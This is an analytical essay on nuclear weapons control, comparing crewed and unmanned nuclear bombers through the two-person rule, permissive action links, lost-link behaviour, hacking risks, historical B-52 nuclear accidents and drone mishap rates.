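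A lock can also stop a valid order if the code does not arrive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier, and *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2005) records Agnew's recollections of the military's opposition. The locks spread unevenly, and Blair told Burr that Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977. He thought American nuclear control had leaned much more toward "always" than "never".

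Stern said in 1961 that the attack signal to airborne bombers included something a suitably equipped weapon needed in order to function. Clawson, the former B-52 flyer, remembered no such lock. Both could be right if Clawson's aircraft carried older weapons.

A PAL protects against an attack without orders by a crew that lacks the code, but not against a false order that arrives with the right code.

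### How much two people help

The earlier example assumed that the two officers made mistakes independently. Another set of invented figures shows how much protection is left when they do not. Suppose a wrongful attack needs both members of a two-person crew, and each would go along with it on 1 occasion in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the attack would go ahead on 1 occasion in 1,000,000.

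But both people may believe the same false order, or rely on a check that nobody made, as at Minot Air Force Base in 2007, when crews loaded live nuclear missiles onto a B-52 by mistake. Suppose a tenth of each person's failures have a cause that affects both. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Their other failures coincide less than once in a million occasions, which barely changes the total. The second person therefore makes a wrongful attack about 10 times less likely. It would be 1,000 times less likely if all failures were independent.

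Requiring two people also makes a valid order fail more often, about 2 times in 1,000 if each person independently fails 1 time in 1,000. The table assumes that the same share of failures has a common cause in both directions.

| People who must act | Share of failures with a common cause | Wrongful attack goes ahead | Valid order fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
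| Two | A tenth | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| Three | A tenth | 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 in 1,000 |
| Two | A hundredth | 1 in 90,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

Adding a third person makes a valid order less likely to be carried out, and it adds almost nothing to safety if all three can fall for the same false order. Reducing the share of errors that have a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth is much more effective. In practice, this means giving the two people different sources of information, or a way to question the order with someone who did not send it.

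The two-person rule seems to stop few valid orders compared with other causes of failure. In the tests of the late 1950s, one bomber in twenty missed the order to continue, 25 times the pair's failure rate in this example.

These figures assume that neither person can act alone. The protection is weaker where one person can act and the other only watches. Suppose the watcher fails to notice or stop a wrongful act one time in ten. Either person could commit the act, so its chance of succeeding is about 2 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 5,000, even with no common causes. This is a reason to build the rule into the equipment. The Titan II missile, for example, needed two keys turned at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

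### Fighters with one pilot

Single-seat fighters are the strongest counterexample to the idea that a nuclear-armed aircraft needs two people aboard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victor Alert* describes the NATO mission in which fighters from the F-84 to the F-15E have stood nuclear alert. Some had two seats, but single-seat F-16s and the F-35A can carry nuclear bombs today with only a pilot. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges this in its text on the two-person rule, which bars anyone with only interim certification from piloting a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, though a fully certified pilot may fly one alone.

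The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022) apply to American and allied fighters that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. The rules partly replace the second crew member with people and barriers on the ground.

| Step with nuclear weapons loaded | Bombers | Fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Running the engines | At least two qualified aircrew | Authorized aircrew only, with a physical barrier to prevent take-off and a two-person check of the cockpit seals afterward |
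| Towing | Two qualified people in the cockpit | One qualified person in the cockpit, with a two-person check of the seals afterward |
| Moving under the aircraft's own power | At least two aircrew aboard | An authenticated message, unless the weapon system's safety requires the move |
| Flying with weapons not ready for a strike | Direction from the appropriate authority | Authorization from the president or the secretary of defense to load them |

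A bomber with its crew aboard can taxi with nuclear weapons in an exercise, but a fighter carrying them normally cannot move under its own power until an authenticated message arrives. The Air Force uses this stricter rule to make up for the fighter's missing crew member.

The rules are stricter still when the pilot is not American. American custodians keep the weapons until an authenticated order to use them arrives, and until then every two-person team must include at least one member of the U.S. armed forces. For American and allied pilots alike, permissive action links also require someone other than the pilot to release a code, so two people are still involved in the attack even though only one is in the aircraft.

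That last arrangement gives some support to the case for unmanned bombers, because if someone on the ground can replace the second crew member, perhaps someone on the ground can replace the first as well. But the Air Force's willingness to reduce the crew to one is weak evidence that it could safely remove the whole crew, since a fighter still has a person aboard who can refuse to drop the bomb. The checks on fighters also come mostly before take-off. An allied pilot takes off after the decision to attack, whereas a bomber can spend hours in the air while that decision is still open, and a lone pilot would be in sole charge of its weapons throughout.

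### Two operators on the ground

Current rules require two aircrew to be in a B-52 whenever it taxis with nuclear weapons, so two operators at a ground station could not replace its crew. The Air Force could write different rules for a different aircraft, as it has for fighters. It cited the B-21's mission profile, not nuclear control, as its reason for giving that aircraft two pilots.

Remote operators could serve much of the purpose of the two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force defines a nuclear weapon system to include its support equipment, facilities and personnel, so a ground station would fall within the rule. Two certified officers could watch each other there as closely as two pilots do, and missile crews already control their weapons from a distance.

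Dividing control among several places is also an old idea. At the 1961 briefing, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter suggested giving host countries their own "Go" code, so that an attack would need both governments' approval. The others agreed that a device on the warhead could require inputs from several sources.

Separating the operators might make them safer than a crew. Two pilots share a cockpit, a radio and often the same understanding of events. Operators at different bases could consult different sources and commanders, which would reduce the share of mistakes they have in common. In the example above, reducing that share from a tenth to a hundredth made a wrongful attack about nine times less likely. But they could not see or physically stop each other, so the equipment would have to prevent either from acting alone.

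An unmanned bomber also has nobody aboard who could tamper with its weapons. The Air Force defines access as being close enough to a nuclear weapon to have the opportunity to tamper with or damage it. Crew members have access for the whole flight, and the two-person rule exists because people with access can be dangerous. Without a crew, the danger would come instead from the people who maintain the aircraft, write its software and run the ground station. The two-person rule could cover them too, but two programmers are less likely to spot a fault in thousands of lines of code than two pilots are to notice one of them reaching for the wrong switch.

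The main advantage of a crew is that pilots authenticate the order inside the aircraft that will carry it out, and then operate the weapon controls themselves. Remote operators would authenticate the order on the ground and send a command, which the aircraft's computers would have to accept or reject. If a fault or an intruder changed or created a command after that point, no person would check it before the aircraft released the weapon. Better codes would make this less likely, but a computer would still carry out any command that came with a valid code. A pilot might question such an order if it came in peacetime.

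A crew can also relock or disable the weapons without outside help, whereas remote operators could do so only while their connection to the aircraft worked.

Remote control could also give two people power over many more weapons. Suppose 40 bombers each have their own crew, and each crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a wrongful attack. If the crews fail independently, the chance that at least one bomber attacks is about 1 in 250. If one pair of operators controlled all 40, the chance of a wrongful attack would fall to 1 in 10,000, but all 40 bombers could attack at once. The average number of bombers involved is the same in both cases, but an attack by 40 would be far harder to keep from becoming a full nuclear war. The Air Force could avoid this by giving each aircraft its own pair of operators, but that would take as many people as putting two pilots in each cockpit.

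## Controlling a nuclear bomber with nobody aboard

Operators on the ground control an unmanned bomber entirely over a radio or satellite connection, from confirming an order to relocking the weapons. If the connection fails, the aircraft follows instructions written beforehand. The main argument against unmanned nuclear bombers is that the connection and the instructions together are not reliable enough to control a nuclear weapon.

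### Live weapons on patrol

Alexander Velez-Green's 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* begins with an unconfirmed report from Russia. Unnamed officials quoted in *Pravda* had said that a planned hypersonic bomber would have an unmanned version. Velez-Green accepts that many things "can and should be automated", but argues that nuclear bombers should not be. Horowitz and colleagues, who cite the article, warn that a malfunction or a situation the designers did not foresee could take such an aircraft out of its owner's control and lead to accidental escalation.

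Escalation is accidental when a state does something escalatory without meaning to, for example because equipment fails. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not know it is crossing an opponent's red line. An unmanned bomber could cause accidental escalation by drifting over a border because of a navigation fault, or inadvertent escalation if its government sent it on a patrol that the other side took for the start of an attack.

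Horowitz and colleagues mainly emphasize that an unmanned bomber, unlike a missile, can go on patrol. They argue that a government that sent one out would have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to remote links and onboard automation. This is literally true only if the software is allowed to attack without an order. If it releases no weapon until it receives a valid command, the president still decides whether to attack. The government then depends on the link and the software to carry out an order to attack and, throughout the patrol, not to attack without one. The 2017 CNAS report *Drone Proliferation* describes this more exactly as placing "an enormous amount of trust" in the aircraft's autonomy and communications.

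SAC trusted its crews just as heavily, but a crew on board has physical custody of the weapons and can prevent their use even if every radio fails. Ground crews have custody of an unmanned bomber's weapons until take-off and again after landing, but nobody has custody during the flight. Control in flight consists of codes and commands, which work only if the aircraft receives them and its equipment responds correctly.

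In slides for a 2020 talk to U.S. Strategic Command's academic alliance, Horowitz listed "Cannot maintain positive human control" among the theoretical downsides of unmanned nuclear platforms. The weaker claim in the 2019 paper, that encrypted links and fail-safe measures "cannot always guarantee effective control", is easier to defend.

### When the link fails

Lost link, the loss of connection between an unmanned aircraft and its operators, happens often enough that designers have to decide in advance what the aircraft should do. *DesCert* (2022) describes a design in which the drone and its ground station exchange a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the drone receives no heartbeat for three seconds, it flies to a preset point, circles there and tries for five seconds to reconnect. If that fails, it returns to its launch site and ends the mission. It also returns after three interruptions,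 because the link is unreliable.

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes how drones flying over cities should respond to failures. A drone hovers if it briefly loses an outside service, and returns to base if it permanently loses communications. If it can no longer navigate, it looks for somewhere to land. If it cannot land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

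All these responses end with the drone on the ground, where it can do little harm. But a nuclear bomber that came down by parachute in an unplanned place would be an emergency in itself. The only safe place for it is a guarded base, which may be hours away.

The designers of an unmanned bomber could choose among four basic responses to a failed link. The table shows what would result from each if the link failed while the bomber was on patrol and had not received an attack order.

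| Preset response | The link fails by accident | An enemy jams the link | An enemy has destroyed the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | The bomber lands, and the patrol is short of one aircraft | The enemy sends the bomber home without firing a shot | The bomber flies away from the war, perhaps toward a ruined base |
| Keep circling | Operators have time to restore the link | The bomber stays in the area with nobody in control while the enemy looks for it | The bomber circles until fuel runs low, and then needs another instruction |
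| Continue the mission | The bomber attacks because a radio broke | The enemy's jamming brings on a nuclear attack that nobody ordered | The bomber retaliates, which its government may have wanted |
| Disable the weapon | The weapon is useless until technicians restore it | The enemy disarms the bomber from a distance | The bomber cannot retaliate |

The aircraft receives no signal in any of the three columns. Silence may mean that the president has given no order, or that the order has not got through. A bomber that attacks when it receives no signal will sometimes attack without an order, which violates "never", while one that holds back will sometimes fail to carry out a valid order, which violates "always". No preset response can avoid both errors, because the software cannot tell the two situations apart.

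Circling only postpones the choice, while disabling the weapon settles it in favor of "never". The drawback, which the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes for nuclear forces in general, is that an enemy is more likely to succeed in destroying or deactivating weapons that their owner has separated from the command network and covered with safeguards.

Designers could try to solve this problem by giving the aircraft more evidence, as the Soviet Perimeter system was supposed to do by looking for nuclear explosions as well as for silence from the General Staff. That evidence would have to be very reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the link fails by accident on 1 patrol in 100 and an enemy destroys the command on 1 patrol in 100,000. Accidents then cause about 1,000 silences for every one caused by an attack. If the bomber also has a sensor that always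 detects a real nuclear explosion and raises a false alarm on only 1 patrol in 1,000, an accidental silence and a false alarm coincide on 1/100 × 1/1,000 of patrols, or 1 in 100,000, which is as often as a real attack. A bomber that retaliated whenever it had both silence and an alarm would be wrong half the time.

Jamming would make the odds worse, since an enemy has reasons to jam the link long before destroying a headquarters. The calculation also assumes that the link and the sensor fail independently, but one electrical fault could affect both.

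### What a crew does in silence

A crew that hears nothing has the same problem. Positive control solves it by requiring the crew to return, and designers could give an unmanned bomber the same rule. Being unable to satisfy both "always" and "never" is therefore not by itself a reason to put people aboard.

The stronger argument for a crew is that it depends less on the communications link. SAC's crews on airborne alert needed only one coded message to commit them to combat, and could do everything else alone. Operators who fly a bomber remotely need a two-way connection for as long as they want to remain in control. Designers can reduce this to a single short message only by leaving the rest of the mission, including the release of the weapon, to software.

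If the link fails after the bomber has received a valid attack order and the bomber continues, it does what a crew would do, but nobody can stop it. If it turns back instead, an enemy can defeat the attack by jamming. A third design requires a separate release command from the ground, so a person still makes the final decision. A crew can make that decision without a link, but this design needs one close to the target, where the enemy's jammers are likely to be strongest, which makes it the easiest to jam.

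A cautious government would probably program its bombers to circle for a while, then lock their weapons and fly home. Like positive control, this gives up some of "always" for the sake of "never". The remaining danger is that the aircraft does not do what its designers intended. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) reports, from a search of online discussions, that the most common cause of drones flying away from their owners was the "return to home" setting. Posts about consumer drones are poor evidence about military aircraft, but any aircraft that returns by itself must track its position, and electromagnetic interference can disturb a drone's compass and radio link at the same time.

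An enemy can also deliberately attack both the aircraft's communications link and its navigation. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that false GPS coordinates can change a drone's flight path and that jamming equipment is cheap and simple. If jamming cut the link, the aircraft might have to find its way home with navigation that the same enemy was trying to mislead. Horowitz and colleagues cite the American RQ-170 drone that came down in Iran in 2011 as an example of how a fail-safe may not be enough.

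### Hacking and the empty cockpit

A hacker can break into the aircraft's systems through the radio link its operators use. Jamming the link only stops messages, but a hacker who gets through can send new ones or change how the aircraft behaves. Even without setting off the weapon, a hacker could do damage by ordering a false recall in the middle of a war, changing the bomber's course or making it crash.

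Horowitz and colleagues accept that hackers can attack any digital system, but argue that an unmanned aircraft is more exposed because a crew aboard could shut down a compromised system or physically disconnect it. On an unmanned bomber, software would have to detect and stop the intrusion, and the intruder may already control that software. A senior U.S. defense official said in Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?* that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to.

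A crew has less direct control over a modern bomber than over an old one. In 2007, a software fault disabled the navigation, parts of the fuel systems and some communications of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. Their pilots could not prevent it. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, and Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow uses. If a bomber's flight controls and weapon release both run through computers, its crew can override a faulty or compromised system only where designers have provided switches that work independently of it.

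Designers could build independent cutoffs into an unmanned bomber too. For instance, a timer could lock the weapons if no valid message arrived within a set period. But the timer would be another preset response to silence, and an enemy could trigger it by jamming communications. A crew can look at what is happening before deciding whether to use a cutoff.

Horowitz and colleagues point out that switching off the link after take-off and letting the aircraft fly itself would close some routes for a hacker but leave others. Somebody could tamper with the aircraft on the ground, or infect the software that technicians use to maintain it, and the malicious code would then travel with the bomber. Between 2012 and 2017, Defense Department testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development, in some cases using fairly simple tools.

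Switching off the link also makes it impossible to recall the bomber. The aircraft would be in a lost-link state for the whole patrol, following its preset instructions until it landed. If those instructions allowed no attack without an order, the bomber could not attack at all, because no order could reach it. To be of any military use, it would have to take off with an order to attack, or with permission to attack under certain conditions.

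A receiver that accepts only short coded messages would be a compromise. Operators could still order an attack or a recall, and an intruder would have fewer ways to break in. But because the bomber would never transmit, operators could not confirm that it had received a recall, or tell whether it was circling as ordered or had crashed.

### A third party's war

Hacking could lead to catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes a war between two others. Horowitz and colleagues describe a scenario where someone breaks into one state's military system and uses it to attack another state, which then retaliates against the system's owner. They consider this unlikely but list it as the worst case.

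An intruder who took over the aircraft would still find it difficult to set off a nuclear weapon, because they would also have to defeat the weapon's coded locks. But turning the bomber toward a border might be enough to cause a crisis. Officers on the other side would see a nuclear bomber approaching while its owner insisted that it had lost control, and a government that was really attacking might say the same. The excuse is much less believable for a crewed bomber, since the crew would have to be disloyal or badly deceived.

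Opponents may also be quicker to shoot at an unmanned aircraft. CNAS surveyed drone experts and members of the public in the United States and India, and found them more willing to use force against an opponent's drones than against its crewed aircraft. They were also less inclined to escalate after an attack on one of their own drones. Two incidents in 2015 fit this pattern. Syria reportedly shot down an American Predator, and Turkey shot down a suspected Russian drone near the Syrian border. Neither incident led to retaliation.

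This restraint might make an unmanned bomber less dangerous, because a government that has lost no pilots is under less pressure to avenge them. But the restraint developed around drones that carried cameras or small missiles. An opponent that expected little retaliation for shooting down a drone might shoot down a nuclear bomber without knowing what it was. The bomber's nuclear weapons would then lie in wreckage that its owner might not be able to reach, possibly on the opponent's territory.

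### Missiles already fly without people

General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any of this justified a cockpit. He told reporters that nobody had shown him anything that "requires a person in the airplane", even for the nuclear mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He reasoned that the country trusts unmanned ballistic missiles with nuclear weapons, according to the Atlantic Council's *Does the Long-Range Strike Bomber need nuclear capability*.

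Cartwright was right that the United States lets warheads travel without people aboard. Hruby and Miller note that a ballistic missile flies to a target that people chose beforehand. A cruise missile is in effect a small unmanned aircraft. If a bomber released one 3,000 km from its target, the missile would fly for about three and a half hours at 850 km/h, and nobody could call it back.

These weapons differ from an unmanned bomber in what people have decided before the flight begins. The table compares them by the last human decision and whether anyone can reverse it.

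| Weapon | Last human decision | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Launch, about 30 minutes before impact for a missile from a distant silo | No |
| Cruise missile | Launch or release, up to several hours before impact | No |
| Crewed bomber with gravity bombs | The crew drops the bomb near the target | No, but until then the crew can stop, and commanders can recall it by radio |
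| Crewed bomber with cruise missiles | The crew releases the missile, up to 3,000 km from the target | No, but the crew and commanders can stop the attack until release |
| Unmanned bomber with remote release | Operators send the release command | No, but until then operators can stop the attack if the link works |
| Unmanned bomber that attacks by itself after an order | Operators send the attack order, perhaps hours before release | Only if a recall reaches the aircraft before release |

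A crewed bomber is less reversible than its supporters sometimes suggest. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *B-52 Bomber No Longer Delivers Nuclear Gravity Bombs*, the B-52 now delivers nuclear weapons only by cruise missile. Every nuclear attack by a B-52 would therefore include a long missile flight that neither the crew nor the president could stop.

Unlike a missile, an unmanned bomber can turn around after launch. Adam Lowther, then a professor at the Air Force Research Institute, listed this among the advantages of an unmanned nuclear aircraft in Armed Forces Journal's *Unmanned and nuclear* (2009). Some other unmanned weapons would be much worse than a bomber in this respect. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo, at its reported top speed, would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, beside Greenland, to New York.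 If nobody could recall it, it might still be on its way after the two governments had agreed to end the war.

Whether an unmanned bomber would improve control depends on what it replaced. If a country replaced its silo missiles with unmanned bombers, its leaders would gain hours in which to call off an attack. Taking the crews out of existing bombers would add no time, and it would remove the people who can act without radio contact.

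But being able to recall a weapon also encourages a government to send it out earlier and more often. The Atlantic Council notes that an enemy would detect a single missile launch from an American silo almost at once and might respond with nuclear weapons. No sensible government would launch one as a precaution, so no silo missiles are in the air during a crisis. Suppose instead that a country kept ten armed unmanned bombers in the air for 30 days, the equivalent of 300 day-long patrols. If the link failed by accident on 1 patrol in 100, as in the earlier example, a nuclear bomber would end up flying on preset instructions about three times that month, without any attack or decision to attack. Crewed bombers on the same patrols would lose contact too, but there would still be people aboard with the weapons.

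The best answer to Cartwright is that a government gives up control of a missile after deciding to use it, but could lose control of an unmanned bomber while still trying to avoid war. Any missile that can wait in the air poses the same risk. Hruby and Miller describe Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Russia said could stay up for days and might be able to loiter. If it waited for permission to strike, it would raise most of the same problems as an unmanned bomber and would have no safe way to return.

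Hruby and Miller also note that the nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams proposed banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems that people cannot recall or redirect in a crisis. An unmanned bomber with a working link would meet that standard, but one that had switched off its link to keep out hackers would not. Hruby and Miller preferred to ban all fully autonomous nuclear systems until the technology was better understood, partly because such a ban would probably be easier to verify.

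### What better technology could change

Much of this argument dates from 2016 to 2021, and some of it concerns technology that engineers have since improved or could improve. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run without human control in tasks as risky as nuclear operations. In 2021, Hruby and Miller still listed route planning without GPS, reliable object recognition and defense against cyberattacks as unsolved problems. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and an unmanned bomber with 2026 software could probably diagnose a fault, navigate without satellites and choose a safe runway much better than the aircraft they had in mind.

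This weakens the objection, which Lowther attributed to critics in 2009, that an unmanned aircraft can only follow its programming while a pilot can adapt. A simple rule such as "go home if you hear nothing" is easy to test but performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee. Software that can interpret new situations might perform better in them, but the remaining problem is that its designers cannot list beforehand everything it might do. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. The safest approach for an unmanned bomber is probably to let such software fly the aircraft but exclude it from any decision about the weapons.

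Links would be less likely to fail by accident if signals could travel through several satellites, or through long-endurance aircraft that relay messages when satellites fail. But more reliable links would also make silence stronger evidence of an attack. If accidents caused a lost link on only 1 patrol in 10,000, an accidental silence and a false alarm from the sensor in the earlier example would coincide on 1 patrol in 10 million. A real attack would then be 100 times more common than this double error. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find those odds good enough to let its bombers retaliate automatically. About 1 in 100 of those retaliations would still be a mistake, and many more would be if an enemy was jamming the link.

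No improvement in the link would let an aircraft tell whether an order was never given or was blocked by an enemy. It also would not give anyone physical custody of a weapon in an empty aircraft. A robot with access to the weapons might be able to disconnect them, but an intruder could attack its software too.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) finds that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use, and that even the relative optimists see a substantial risk in removing people from the decision. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions and in their execution probably outweigh the benefits. Only the point about execution applies directly to removing a bomber's crew, because remote operators could still make every decision.

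Other countries would also have to judge what an unmanned bomber might do. Horowitz and colleagues, discussing threats of automatic retaliation, observe that a state can hardly demonstrate before a crisis what its software will do. It would be just as hard to prove that a bomber will go home if it loses its communications link. Foreign inspectors could look at the code, but the owner could load a different version after they left.

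## Accidents and losses, with and without crews

There is no public record of an unmanned bomber flying with nuclear weapons. The closest evidence comes from unmanned aircraft that carried cameras or conventional weapons, and from crewed bombers that carried nuclear ones.

### Unmanned aircraft that went astray

In December 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, came down in Iran, and Iranian television soon showed it almost intact. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the aircraft and landed it, while American officials said it had malfunctioned. Neither government has published enough evidence to settle which account is right. President Obama asked for the aircraft back, but Iran kept it and later displayed what it said were copies. A violent crash would have left Iran with less to study, so a gentle landing is not always the safest outcome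 when a flight fails.

In September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on toward the border with Tajikistan. An American F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. The operators regained contact before the drone reached the ground and steered it into a mountain. In Syria, another Reaper crashed after its operators lost control. Coalition aircraft then destroyed the wreck to keep it from the enemy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

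Russia's S-70, a flying-wing drone that weighs roughly 20 tonnes, is closer to a bomber in size. In October 2024, a Russian fighter reportedly shot down an S-70 that was flying near it over eastern Ukraine. Russia has not explained why. The most likely reason is that the drone's operators had lost control of it and wanted to keep Ukraine from capturing it. Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage anyway, because it fell on territory that Ukraine held.

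A government could shoot down its own stray nuclear bomber if it had a fighter close enough. But it would be crashing a nuclear weapon on purpose, and whoever controlled the ground below would probably reach the weapon first.

The most recent comparable loss was a U.S. Navy MQ-4C Triton, a maritime relative of the RQ-4 Global Hawk. On 9 April 2026, it was returning to Sicily from a patrol over the Persian Gulf when it transmitted the code for a lost communications link. The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) describes how it descended from 52,000 feet to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes and then vanished from flight-tracking sites. By then it had reportedly switched to the code for a general emergency.

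According to Zona Militar, the Navy confirmed the crash five days later in a one-line entry that withheld the location. It declined to give Breaking Defense any details. The cause was still unknown when TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* (2026) appeared. The lost link may have been a symptom rather than the cause, since an electrical failure could both cut the connection and bring down the aircraft. Ships might have to clear mines before the wreck could be recovered, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026).

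Unmanned aircraft also crash while their operators are in control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap* (2025) describes a Reaper whose propeller came uncoupled from its engine in December 2024. Its crew on the ground worked through their checklists for 16 minutes, shut down the engine and ditched the aircraft in the sea, losing contact only shortly before it hit the water. Pilots aboard could hardly have done more, since the aircraft had only one engine. The Air Force never recovered the wreckage.

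### Bombers that crashed with nuclear weapons

When a nuclear bomber failed on one of SAC's armed flights in the 1960s, its crew could try to land it. On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two thermonuclear bombs began losing fuel from its right wing. The crew tried to land at their base near Goldsboro, North Carolina, but the wing failed on the approach and the aircraft broke up. Five of the eight men aboard survived. One bomb came down under its parachute, and the other plunged into a muddy field, where part of it remains.

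The crew had not armed the bombs. But as the aircraft broke up, the forces on the bombs were similar to those in parts of a deliberate release, and the bomb with the open parachute went through most of its arming sequence. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the engineering of American nuclear weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The crew controlled that switch from the cockpit and had left it in the safe position.

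This gives the crew some credit, but only for leaving the switch alone. A computer that had sent no arming command would have left it in the same position. Once the wing failed, the crew could do nothing about the bombs. Jones thought a stray electrical current during the breakup could plausibly have operated the switch anyway.

Another B-52 with two nuclear weapons crashed near Yuba City, California, seven weeks later. A loss of cabin pressure forced the crew to fly lower, where the engines burned more fuel, and the aircraft ran out. The commander ordered the others to bail out and stayed aboard down to about 4,000 feet to steer the aircraft away from a populated area. This was a real contribution by a pilot, although a loss of cabin pressure would not have forced an unmanned bomber to descend.

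On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker while refueling over the coast of southern Spain. All four men on the tanker and three of the seven on the bomber died. Three of the bomber's four thermonuclear bombs fell on land around the village of Palomares, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the countryside. The Navy took about 80 days to find and raise the fourth bomb. The bomber's surviving crew had parachuted from the disintegrating aircraft and could not control where the bombs fell.

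Two years later, on 21 January 1968, seat cushions stowed by a heating vent caught fire in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The crew fought the fire until smoke filled the cockpit, waited until they saw the lights of the base below, and ejected. Six of the seven survived. The bomber flew on with four thermonuclear bombs and nobody aboard, passed over the base, turned around and hit the sea ice about 12 km away. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and spread plutonium across the ice.

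For a short time, the Thule aircraft was an unmanned nuclear bomber. Crews sometimes have to eject, so a crewed bomber does not guarantee that someone will stay with the weapons until the aircraft lands or crashes. Two of these four accidents also began in systems or furnishings that the aircraft needed only because it had people aboard.

The bombs at Palomares and Thule did not cause a nuclear explosion because the crews had not armed them and because they were designed to be "one-point safe". In a nuclear weapon, conventional explosives have to go off in a precise pattern to compress the nuclear material. If a one-point safe bomb's explosives go off from a single point, as in a crash or fire, they produce almost no nuclear yield. This protection did not depend on the crew, but it did not contain the plutonium.

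SAC might have mistaken an accidental nuclear explosion at Thule for a Soviet attack. The bomber was there to watch a radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles, so that SAC could tell a broken communications line from an attack. Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* that an accidental explosion could have cut off contact with both the radar station and the bomber, which is what SAC would have expected at the start of a war.

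### The missiles that left Minot by mistake

The most serious American failure of control over nuclear weapons in recent decades involved an aircraft in working order. On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52, six under each wing, to be flown to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. All twelve should have had dummy warheads, but the six under one wing still had their nuclear warheads.

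The crew that collected the missiles from storage did not examine them properly, and the people who towed them to the aircraft did not notice the error. The base's munitions control center failed to check the missiles' status in its records. A member of the bomber's crew then inspected only the set with the dummy warheads. The aircraft stood on the tarmac overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next morning. It stood there for about nine more hours before a ground crew discovered the warheads, which had been missing for about a day and a half without anyone noticing.

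These four checks were far from independent. People late in the process assumed that those before them had done their checks, and a shared habit of skipping steps weakened all four. The two-person rule gave no protection because nobody applied it to weapons they believed were harmless.

The error also weakens the argument that a crew provides physical custody. The crew did not know they had six nuclear warheads under the wing, so they could not have followed the rules about avoiding populated areas or making weapons safe in an emergency. An unmanned aircraft would have no crew member to inspect its missiles, but a fifth careful person checking them on the ground would have been just as useful as a crew member doing so.

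Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff after this error and another in which the service shipped nuclear fuses to Taiwan, labeled as helicopter batteries. According to Armed Forces Journal, the reviews that followed contributed to the creation of Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the bombers and silo missiles.

### Serious mishaps per flight hour

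Accident stories cannot show how often aircraft fail, because they leave out the flights on which nothing happened. The U.S. military therefore counts "Class A" mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. A mishap is Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million.

In fiscal year 2023, the Air Force's Class A mishap rate was 1.18 for crewed aircraft and 2.91 for unmanned ones, according to Air Force Times (2024). That was a bad year for unmanned aircraft, which had nine such mishaps. They had three in fiscal 2025 through early August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If they flew as many hours per month as in 2023, their rate would have been about 1.2, almost the same as the 2023 rate for crewed aircraft.

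Rates for particular aircraft are less current, and the Air Force's public figures for the MQ-9 stop at 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts an average of 7.2 Class A mishaps a year from 2015, while the Air Force Safety Center's table gives about 5.4. Judging by the 2023 rate, unmanned aircraft flew about 300,000 hours that year. If the MQ-9 flew about as many hours a year in the earlier period, its rate was between 1.8 and 2.4 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours.

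The RQ-4 Global Hawk started much worse. In 2012, Bloomberg calculated from Air Force data that it had about 15 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, five times the average for the whole fleet. That figure is old, and an aircraft type's accident rate usually falls as its users gain experience. But it may be a better guide to an unmanned bomber's first years than the Reaper's recent record, because the bomber would also be a new and complicated aircraft in a small fleet.

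The B-52's rate of serious mishaps over its whole service since the 1950s is roughly 1.3 per 100,000 flight hours. The rate for any single year is close to meaningless because bomber fleets are so small. If 76 B-52s each fly 300 hours in a year, the annual rate is 4.4 with one serious mishap and zero with none. For 20 B-2s flying the same hours each, one mishap produces a rate of almost 17.

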